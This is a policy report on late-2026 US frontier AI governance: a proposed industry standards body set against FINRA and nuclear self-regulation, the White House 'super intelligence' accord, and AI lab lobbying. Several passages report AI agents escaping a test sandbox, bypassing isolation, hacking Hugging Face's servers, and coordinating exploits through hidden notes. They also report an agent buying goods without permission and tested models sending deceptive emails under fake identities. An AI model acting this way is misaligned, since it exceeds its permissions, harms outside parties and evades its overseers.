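The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. 李 writes that its main tasks would be to support outside testing before release, set rules for how labs report safety incidents, and certify auditors. It would also spell out how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments.

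The working group had not yet decided who could join or whether the authority would test models itself. Some members thought that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had too few resources for the job and wanted to supplement its tests. For the top posts, the group was considering former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, former Biden adviser Arati Prabhakar and former Trump adviser Sriram Krishnan, but it had not yet approached everyone on its list. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was a possible scientific adviser. METR already evaluates the labs' models, so Barnes might have to help decide whether METR qualified as an auditor.

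The companies do not appear to have launched the authority by early December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies agreed, under the White House accord of September, to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The first auditors may therefore start work before the authority exists to certify them.

### How FINRA works

Congress created the legal basis for FINRA in 1938 with the Maloney Act, which let brokers form associations to police themselves under the SEC. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' national association merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its member firms. With few exceptions, a firm that trades securities for the public must belong to FINRA, so a firm that loses its membership loses most of its business.

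FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members, whose fees depend partly on their revenue and staff numbers. It licenses the people who sell securities and watches the markets for manipulation, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

Suppose a brokerage has misled customers about a risky product. FINRA's examiners can inspect its books, demand documents and question its staff under oath. Refusing to cooperate is itself an offence. Most firms that FINRA accuses of breaking a rule settle. If this one doesn't settle, a FINRA panel hears the case and can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. In 2021 the trading app Robinhood agreed to pay a fine of $57 million, plus about $13 million to customers, over false information, system outages and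 other failures.

The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, can rewrite them, and can punish FINRA for failing to enforce them. FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who have no material business ties to member firms, and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably can't exercise such a power alone.

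FINRA has critics on several sides. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes how power has gradually moved from the private body to the SEC, making self-regulation increasingly federal. Others have called such bodies an "administrative state inside the administrative state". Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) mentions this charge but supports the model for AI, arguing that ordinary federal rulemaking is too slow for it. FINRA also missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, the largest of its time. Its examiners and their predecessors regularly inspected his brokerage but did not discover that his investment business, which lay largely outside their jurisdiction, was a sham.

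An AI body would not have to answer to the SEC. Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission a similar role over the industry body that writes reliability standards for the electricity grid, so Fortune (2026) is too narrow in calling the SEC the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. Rather than use the SEC, Thomas would build a supervisor from CAISI, pointing out that the SEC has no experts or security clearances for judging whether a model could help with a biological attack.

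### What the planned authority would share with FINRA

Under the AI companies' plan, the authority would write common standards, as FINRA does for brokers. The companies have not said that it would also have FINRA's powers to enforce its standards.

| Feature | FINRA | Planned authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Federal statute | None reported; presumably a private agreement |
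| **Membership** | Compulsory for most firms that deal with the public | Undecided |
| **Money** | Fees from members | Not reported; presumably the founding companies |
| **Rules** | Binding, after SEC approval | Standards on testing, incident reports and auditors' qualifications |
| **Inspection** | Its own examiners, who can demand records | Outside auditors whom it certifies; its own testing undecided |
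| **Penalties** | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| **Supervisor** | The SEC | None |
| **Appeals** | To the SEC, then a federal court | Not reported |

The missing penalties would be hard to add without compulsory membership. In the earlier game between two labs, testing became the better choice only when the penalty for skipping it was above one point. A lab that can resign from a voluntary body won't accept a penalty larger than its membership is worth. If membership is worth half a point, the lab will accept a penalty of at most half a point, so it still gains by skipping the tests. FINRA doesn't have this problem because a broker that resigns to avoid a fine also gives up its business with the public.

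The companies could raise the value of membership. Customers might insist on certified models, or insurers might charge uncertified labs more. The government could also buy only from labs that meet the standards, which Thomas suggests doing until Congress passes a law.

The authority would also depend on very few payers. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so 100 engineers would cost $100 million a year before any spending on computing power. If the three founders split that equally, each would pay about $33 million, and any one of them could remove a third of the budget by leaving. FINRA has roughly 3,000 member firms, none of which could do it much damage by leaving. Thomas would avoid the problem by funding an AI regulator through a charge on companies that sell computing power, with minimum and maximum rates set by law.

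### An agent breaks out of its test environment

Suppose a member lab asks an agent to solve a security puzzle in a sandbox. The agent finds a way onto the internet and breaks into another company's server, roughly as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The lab's engineers notice a day later and shut the agent down. FINRA has no rules on AI agents, so the first column below is inferred from its powers over brokers. In the second column, entries marked as inference go beyond the press reports.

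| | With FINRA-style powers | Under the plan as reported |
|---|---|---|
| **Who would be told** | The authority, by a deadline in a binding rule; the supervising agency could ask for the report | The authority would set standards for incident reports, but the recipient and deadline are not public |
| **Who would investigate** | The authority's own staff, who could demand the logs and question the engineers | Probably the lab itself, perhaps with a certified auditor (inference) |
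| **What penalty could follow** | Anything from extra testing to a fine or suspension, with a right of appeal | None reported; at most public criticism or loss of membership (inference) |

The right to demand logs would matter most, because the lab has an interest in describing the escape as minor. If the authority had powers like FINRA's, the lab would commit an offence by withholding the logs. Under the plan as reported, though, an auditor might see only what the lab agreed to show.

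A well-designed regulator would probably not punish the lab severely for one escape. Thomas wants most cases to end in an agreed remedy. The industry body would impose the lighter sanctions, such as stricter monitoring of a repeat offender, while the government supervisor would keep the power to impose large fines or withdraw a model. Expulsion might be too drastic ever to use, because membership would be compulsory and an expelled lab could presumably no longer release frontier models in the United States.

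The planned authority might also lack a standard for the test itself. Press accounts describe testing before a model's release, but Thomas would also apply the rules to models that a developer uses only internally.

Without an effective authority, the lab would still have some reason to report. The US agencies' voluntary October practices include making such reports. The company that owned the server could also sue if it discovered where the attack had come from. Even an unenforced reporting standard could help labs learn from each other's escapes by having them describe those escapes in the same way. But the three companies behind the plan can already do this through the Frontier Model Forum.

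### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

The chemical industry has tried something close to the planned authority. In December 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association adopted it at the end of the 1980s. The association required its members to accept principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. But in the early years, companies largely assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel anyone for breaking the codes.

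Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the US government's inventory of toxic releases to follow more than 3,000 chemical facilities, owned by both members and non-members, from 1987 to 1996. Larger plants tend to pollute more, so King and Lenox estimated each facility's expected emissions from its size and line of business, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that figure. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals.

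Companies that polluted more were more likely to be members, which might only mean that the programme attracted those with the most to improve. But members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that industries have difficulty regulating themselves without explicit sanctions, because some companies will join for the reputation and do little of the work.

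The study relied on emissions that companies reported themselves, and companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for such differences in 2013 and still found that members' plants did worse, emitting about 16% more toxic pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. In a companion study, though, they found that the programme reduced accidents. That is encouraging for a body that would deal with escaped agents, which resemble accidents more than steady pollution. However, a chemical company has a strong interest in preventing an explosion at its own plant, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from its emissions. The break-in at Hugging Face embarrassed OpenAI, but the intrusion happened on someone else's servers, so in that respect it was more like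 pollution.

The US nuclear industry is a more hopeful example. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every US operator belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators inspects and grades each plant. INPO presents the grades to the operators' chief executives at a meeting but doesn't make them public. A poor grade can also raise an operator's insurance costs. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credits INPO with greatly improving how operators ran their plants. The title refers to the industry's belief that one more serious accident anywhere could close every plant.

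INPO could not always succeed alone, and its peer pressure worked much better once a regulator had shown that it could close a plant. INPO repeatedly warned the owner of the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania about poor management, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the station down after learning that control room staff had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

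AI companies share some of the nuclear operators' fear, since a disaster at one lab could bring harsh rules for all of them. But most nuclear operators of that period were local monopolies and could show each other their methods without losing customers, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete for the same customers. The AI companies also have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to back them. The export controls of June showed that the US government can take a model off the market, but it improvised, with no standards that a private inspector could apply beforehand. As reported, the planned authority resembles Responsible Care in its early years more than it resembles INPO.

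### Who would write the rules

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but questioned "whose interests the rules are protecting", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

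The labs can reply that a test for help with biological weapons doesn't fix prices or divide customers, and that Hassabis's version would exempt a company without a frontier model. But exemption could still put that company at a disadvantage. Hassabis expects the title of "Frontier Lab" to carry "significant prestige", so a bank choosing a supplier might treat a company without it as second-rate. Cohere competes with the three labs and has its own interest in the argument, but the risk it describes is real. 李 reports that the authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Thomas, who supports an industry body, would leave that decision to a government supervisor, because established companies have an interest in setting the benchmarks to suit themselves.

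According to Gold, Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea because he worried that delayed releases could lose the United States its lead. That is a reasonable objection to Hassabis's version, which would eventually make tests a condition of release, but a much weaker one to a body that only writes standards. The working group doesn't expect to evaluate Meta's models in the first round, although the standards could apply to Meta later if its models became capable enough. If opposition from Meta and Nvidia did help to stop the executive order, it removed the federal supervision but not the plan, and Meta may now face standards that its competitors wrote without it.

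Others object to self-regulation itself. Bill Gates said in September that it was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised the labs on similar grounds at a conference in Amsterdam, according to Stan. ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, accepts in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that federal rules should draw on the labs' expertise, but insists that companies that might benefit from weak oversight can't write the rules that bind them. It also argues that developers have retreated from safety commitments over the past year.

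Supporters have a good case for choosing an industry body over an ordinary regulator if the government really supervises it. Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary regulator everything an industry body has, but in practice Congress doesn't let civil servants earn $1 million a year or exempt single agencies from the usual rulemaking procedures. An industry body might also be more independent of politics, since a president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will but could not dismiss its board. These arguments don't help the September plan much, because Thomas relies on a supervisor to check the industry and to write rules when the industry fails to.

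Supporters of the September plan have to argue that it would be faster than legislation. Congress had passed no law, the White House had told the companies to agree first, and a private body could start writing standards within months. Thomas describes a way to add some public authority in the meantime. The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act. The agreement would protect them from antitrust claims, and the body would submit its testing guidelines to CAISI for approval. But starting with a private body could also reduce the pressure for a law. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to fears about AI by creating a new organisation, without solving the problem.

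### Separating standards from the companies' money

The most demanding design advice comes from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept the FINRA model in principle but want to split the work among three organisations with separate budgets. One would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, another would build the testing tools, and the third would evaluate models. AI companies could pay for the tools, perhaps through an engineering group such as MLCommons, and every evaluator could then use them. The companies could not fund any of the work on definitions.

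They compare industry funding to the way credit rating agencies were funded before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate the banks' own securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later collapsed. An AI evaluator that depends on the labs for its budget might also hesitate to fail a model.

According to press accounts, the companies plan nearly the opposite. Their authority would focus on standards, which Nguyen and colleagues most want to keep away from industry money, and might leave testing to others. It would still be an improvement if it made labs use the same tests, but a lab could hardly cite its approval as independent proof of safety. Keeping industry money out of standards also has a practical drawback, since a government or charities would have to fund the standards writer year after year. FINRA itself writes rules with its members' money and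 relies on public governors and the SEC to check its members' influence.

Nguyen and colleagues also want evaluators to have guaranteed access to models. Labs currently decide which models outsiders may test, usually under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. Certified auditors would be little more independent than today's evaluators if the labs kept that right. Anthropic has promised its evaluators ongoing access, but its promise does not bind other labs as a membership rule would.

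Two of their other concerns are specific to AI. The first is security. FINRA's examinations don't normally uncover state secrets, but an AI evaluator could find that a model is able to attack a power grid. The evaluator would have to keep such findings safe, and foreign spies would have a strong reason to target any body with early access to every lab's models. The second is that there is no settled science for measuring what a frontier model can do. Benchmarks soon become too easy, and a certificate issued in March may no longer describe the system in June, after the developer has updated it.

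Foreign governments may not accept the authority's judgements either. Google hopes that other countries will automatically recognise models that a FARO has verified. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies such as the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body. They also doubt that the public would trust one that measures only what companies and security agencies fear, and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* similarly argues that by proposing special rules for some dangers, Google helps to define what counts as an AI problem. One specialised body can't deal with every effect of AI, and a narrow one is more likely to do its job well. But three companies would then have chosen which dangers came first, before any legislature had discussed them.

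## The White House accord of September 2026

While Anthropic, Google and OpenAI planned their own standards body, President Trump ordered officials in June 2026 to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before its release. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary and leaves the checking to the companies and auditors they hire.

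### The June order and the August framework

In May the White House put an earlier order on hold after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks lobbied against it, Semafor reported. That order, which OpenAI had supported, would have created some oversight of powerful new models. The June order, available as an unofficial copy in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, provides for classified benchmarks that the director of the NSA uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It disclaims any licensing requirement.

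On 4 August, officials presented the finished framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies. Those present agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes its contents based on press reports and people familiar with the process. The framework covers closed-source models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, although nobody has clearly defined the last two conditions. Companies submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review it.

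During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment where even the developer's staff have limited access. These restrictions could matter for AI agents, because labs use unreleased models internally and one such model was partly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. But a lab that submits a nearly finished model may already have used earlier versions for months.

Smaller companies complained that they couldn't see the rules. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This spares their developers a review, but customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights also didn't know whether they could submit a model. The omission also exempts the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials most.

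Critics who disagree about regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which wants enforceable federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said officials were concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish the framework because Congress needed it to write a law. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

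Officials need to hide the tests from labs that might train for them, but they do not need to hide the definition of a covered model. Companies need that definition to know whether the framework applies to them.

### Who wrote the accord

By September, the summer's incidents had put pressure on the administration to do more. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The heads of several rival labs had also just called for a slowdown, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed Trump's resistance among the obstacles.

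*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the accord to a conversation between Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in the last full week of September. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent round a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September. Huang helped win over the other guests. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the text.

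These sources are anonymous, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. Still, two news organisations traced the draft to the same person within a day, which is much better evidence of authorship than exists for the 2023 White House commitments. Outsiders cannot tell which sentences officials changed without seeing the successive drafts.

Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for their companies. Musk's company appears as xAI in some accounts and as SpaceX in the White House's later statements. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

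### The four layers

Trump posted the accord on Truth Social the same day. It has one page of text and one page of signatures. The signers state that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and list four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes each layer.

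The Hugging Face break-in shows what the layers might do. In August two OpenAI researchers, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, traced it to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks in a test began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

**Internal controls.** A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company should also ensure its models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Good controls at OpenAI might have detected the agents' notes in May.

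**An internal team** checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal. In the example, it would find out whether anyone had read the alert about the notes and acted on it. Failure to act on warnings is a real weakness in practice. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

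An independent **outside auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work. It could, for instance, plant similar notes in the repository and see whether the alarm goes off. Such a test matters because controls can fail. OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the break-in had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

**A board committee** of independent directors receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. An executive who ignored a warning would risk having to explain this to the board.

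The arrangement resembles the way large companies check their accounts. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US law has required listed companies to maintain internal financial controls and to have outside auditors and an independent audit committee. Zuckerberg also knew a closer model, the 2019 settlement in which Facebook (now Meta) agreed to pay $5 billion over FTC privacy charges and to have a privacy programme, compliance officers, an outside assessor and an independent privacy committee of the board. No report shows that Zuckerberg copied it, and the structure is common enough that he wouldn't have needed to. But in both earlier cases, a government agency could punish a company that broke the rules.

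Under the accord the company also hires the auditor and chooses the directors. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who displease him, and he could stay in control even if an independent committee embarrassed him.

### What "morally binding" amounts to

The accord creates no new legal requirement, as Mascellino notes, and sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. A company that ignored it would mainly risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure. That displeasure could matter, since the administration had used export controls against Anthropic in June, but a president can apply such pressure unevenly, and a later president may not care about the accord.

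Existing law could give the promises a little force. The FTC can act against a company that deceives customers, including by breaking a public promise. Vague promises are hard to enforce this way, because a lab whose agent escaped could reply that it had controls but they failed. If a company copied the accord's commitments into its published safety framework, California could enforce them under SB 53.

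Trump's signature doesn't protect the companies from antitrust law either. They agreed to meet regularly to establish "standards and best practices", less than two weeks after four consumers sued the labs over an alleged pact to slow down. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and encouraged their joint buying of petrol. The Supreme Court held that such encouragement gave no immunity without authority from Congress.

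None of the four layers lets anyone outside a company stop a release. Suppose an auditor tells a lab's board on 1 March that the lab's monitoring of agents doesn't work, and the lab plans to release a model on 10 March. The committee is supposed to make sure the lab fixes the problem, but the lab can release the model before fixing it. The auditor's findings also don't go to the government or the public under the four layers.

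The accord covers AI agents broadly but vaguely. Its first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to agents that a lab uses only internally. The ban on unintended access also addresses the summer's incidents. But the layers contain no rules on limited permissions, human approval, agent identity or incident reports. It is also unclear what counts as "unintended". The agent in Mastercard's test that bought sushi without permission had access to the card details, so it arguably misused a system without hacking one.

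Outside auditors can also introduce a risk that the accord doesn't address. Meta's incident happened during a cybersecurity test, after an outside firm, Irregular, misconfigured the environment and unintentionally gave the model internet access. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations by two models it was testing, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. Auditors who run realistic tests on agents therefore need secure test environments as much as labs do.

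### Why companies that disagree could all sign

Most of the accord's contents were familiar. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes several of the practices as things the six companies already did. The accord also resembles parts of the companies' separate earlier proposals, but it leaves out everything Meta opposed.

| Earlier company position | What the accord contains |
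|---|---|
| **Google, June:** yearly audits of whether a lab follows its own framework | An outside auditor, with no fixed schedule |
| **Amodei, September:** ongoing access for outside evaluators, similar to an employee's | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no guaranteed level of access |
| **Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, September:** a body that writes common standards | Regular meetings about standards, but no new body |
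| **Hassabis, July:** tests that a model must eventually pass before release | Nothing |
| **OpenAI, September:** "evaluation gates" before deployment | Nothing |
| **Amodei, September:** limits on the speed of progress | Nothing |
| **Meta:** no pre-release review | No such review |

The companies could agree on the accord because it covers how each one supervises itself, and their dispute is about who may overrule them. A lab that wants a federal agency to block dangerous models can hire an auditor, and so can a lab that thinks such an agency would make the United States lose its lead. Each company also writes its own controls, so none had to accept a competitor's definition of "safe" to sign.

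Amodei, who had asked for far more, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it a start, and "an accord that the whole industry could come to". Refusing to sign would not have got Anthropic a stricter rule, and it would have looked strange, since the company had been calling for outside evaluators. All the guests at a lunch had to accept the text within about a week, so it was unlikely to contain much that any of them would fight over. Even so, Microsoft and Amazon did not join.

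Critics can also point to the companies' political access. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political action committee aligned with Trump. The donation doesn't explain the accord's wording, since Zuckerberg wrote the draft and OpenAI had supported stricter options. Access explains the wording better, because the executives who agreed on the text run the companies it covers.

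### The first deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. Officials and the six companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, another Reuters report, and Stan give those dates.

| Layer | First step | Deadline | Still without a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | Announce a roadmap and timetable | 31 December 2026 | Full implementation |
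| | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | |
| **Internal team** | Form the team | 31 December 2026 | Its first findings |
| **Outside auditor** | Hire one | 31 December 2026 | The end of the audit |
| **Board committee** | "Aim" to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Repairs to whatever it finds |

These promises are easier to check than the original ones because each company has promised to hire an auditor by December 31. But compliance is weak evidence of safety, because each company sets its own minimum standards. One lab might ban internet access in all its agent tests while another allows it and keeps logs, and both could pass an audit against their own standards. A common standard could come from the planned Standards Authority or from AIUC, a startup that published a framework for AI safety audits in 2025 with input from several AI companies.

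A task force called the Super Intelligence Force represents the government in the arrangement. It is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the SEC. One of the vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who as FTC chairman urged suspicion of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions. They can call the companies in and publish dates, but the pledges remain voluntary. When Stan reported the details on 6 December, the first deadline was more than three weeks away.

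Speaking about the access framework in August, Representative Lori Trahan, who had co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, argued that the subject belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Her argument also applies to the choice of an intelligence chief to run a task force.

### A step towards law or a replacement for it

The signers accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and committed to them regardless. Legislators could do this fairly easily, since the rules on company accounts already provide a model. They would need to specify what auditors must examine, who sees the results and what happens to a company that fails. By then the companies would have audit teams and board committees, so they could hardly call the requirement impossible, much as their earlier pledge in Seoul weakened the case against California's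 law.

The White House has given little sign of wanting that law. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves and praised their "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, JD Vance, speaking at the same day's events, welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which Basu takes to mean that the job was done. On 29 September, Trump asked Congress for only one law, to adopt the term "super intelligence".

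The White House supports some federal legislation on AI. Earlier in 2026 it proposed a national policy framework recommending that Congress override burdensome state AI laws and rely on existing agencies rather than create a new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists the framework as not yet enacted. This proposal makes the accord's relation to state law more important than its sentence about future legislation. The accord itself leaves state law in place, so SB 53 still applies to the largest developers and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January. But if Congress overrode those laws and left the accord as the main federal check on frontier models, unenforceable promises would replace duties that states can enforce.

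So far the evidence suggests that, for the White House, the accord is more a replacement for law than a step towards it. The codification clause has no date or trigger, whereas the companies' 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulation arrived. The December meeting made the promises more precise without making any of them compulsory. But the accord is not to blame for the lack of a federal statute, since Congress had not passed one in the years before it and several members are still trying. Their bills, unlike the accord, would require the companies to decide who can stop a model.

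## Where the companies lobbied against each other

Legislators had asked the companies to take sides on binding rules well before the accord, and the companies often disagreed. In 2024 they split over California's SB 1047, and in 2025 they split over whether Congress should override state AI laws. In the 2026 midterm elections, people at OpenAI and Anthropic paid for rival campaigns.

### Three state bills

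In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047. Kwon argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Google and Meta also sent letters against it. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered xAI. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading labs also supported it.

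Anthropic changed its position as the bill changed. In July it offered to support the bill if Wiener narrowed the state's power to act against a developer before any harm had occurred and dropped a planned state agency for frontier models. Wiener accepted much of this. Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he added that Anthropic was not certain.

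The letter fairly clearly influenced the amendments, since it came before them and dealt with the same points. The case also shows that a company can weaken a bill by offering to support it. The opponents' influence is harder to establish, because Newsom gave his own reasons for the veto.

The labs were closer together on the lighter laws that followed:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
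| **SB 1047 (2024)** | Cautious support after amendments | Opposed; wanted federal rules | Google and Meta opposed; Musk supported |
| **SB 53 (2025)** | Endorsed before the final vote | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead | Meta called the signed law a positive step |
| **RAISE Act (2025)** | Worried that the original was too broad; welcomed the version that Governor Hochul agreed to sign | Welcomed the same version | Investors behind the Leading the Future campaign opposed it |

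By the end of 2025, then, OpenAI and Anthropic could both live with a state law that required companies to publish a safety framework.

Trade associations were slower to change their positions. The Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association lobbied against SB 53 while Anthropic was endorsing it. TechNet, whose members have included Anthropic, opposed SB 1047 even after Amodei's letter. A company can therefore help pay for a campaign against a bill it supports. It may have failed to persuade the association, or it may be happy for the association to express opposition that it doesn't want to express publicly itself. Outsiders usually can't tell which.

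### The rival campaigns of 2026

Most of the AI money in the 2026 elections went through super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Some also have sister organisations that don't have to disclose their donors.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, advocates light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It copied the crypto industry's Fairshake network, which spent heavily in the 2024 elections to reward friendly candidates and punish critics. Congress passed a stablecoin law the following year, so AI investors had reason to think the method worked.

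Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's spending tracker, shows who funded the network. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. OpenAI itself was not a large donor, but its policy chief, Chris Lehane, helped found the network.

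Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Its parent group, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic in February (Anthropic, 2026) and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) stipulated that neither gift could be used to influence an election. This condition has limits, because a group that had planned to spend $20 million of its general funds on public education can use the gift for that and move its own funds to elections. Anthropic's employees also gave about $3.2 million directly to Public First's super PACs, including $1 million from Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

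The totals depend on what one counts:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **What the group says it raised** | Over $140 million with affiliates, by April 2026 | Over $80 million, by June 2026 |
| **Super PAC donations in filings** | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| **Super PAC election spending** | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| **Date of the filings data** | 6 December | 22 October |

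The groups' own fundraising claims cover organisations that don't disclose their donors (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026; *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Public First's super PACs appear to have spent more than they raised, partly because committees report spending within days but most donations only later. Its final total is probably higher than the October figure.

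The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, nearly all of its spending against candidates. Public First spent at least $13.2 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

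| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **New York 12th, Democratic primary** | Leading the Future against Bores, Public First for him | Bores lost |
| **Illinois 2nd, Democratic primary** | Leading the Future spent $1.4 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. | Jackson lost |
| **Illinois 8th, Democratic primary** | Leading the Future spent $1.1 million for Melissa Bean | Bean won |
| **South Carolina Senate, general election** | Leading the Future spent $5.2 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |

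The Illinois results come from Guardrails Alliance (2026), a group that opposes Leading the Future. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Annie Andrews, the Democratic winner there, nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts AI and crypto money together and finds that the side it supported had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election.

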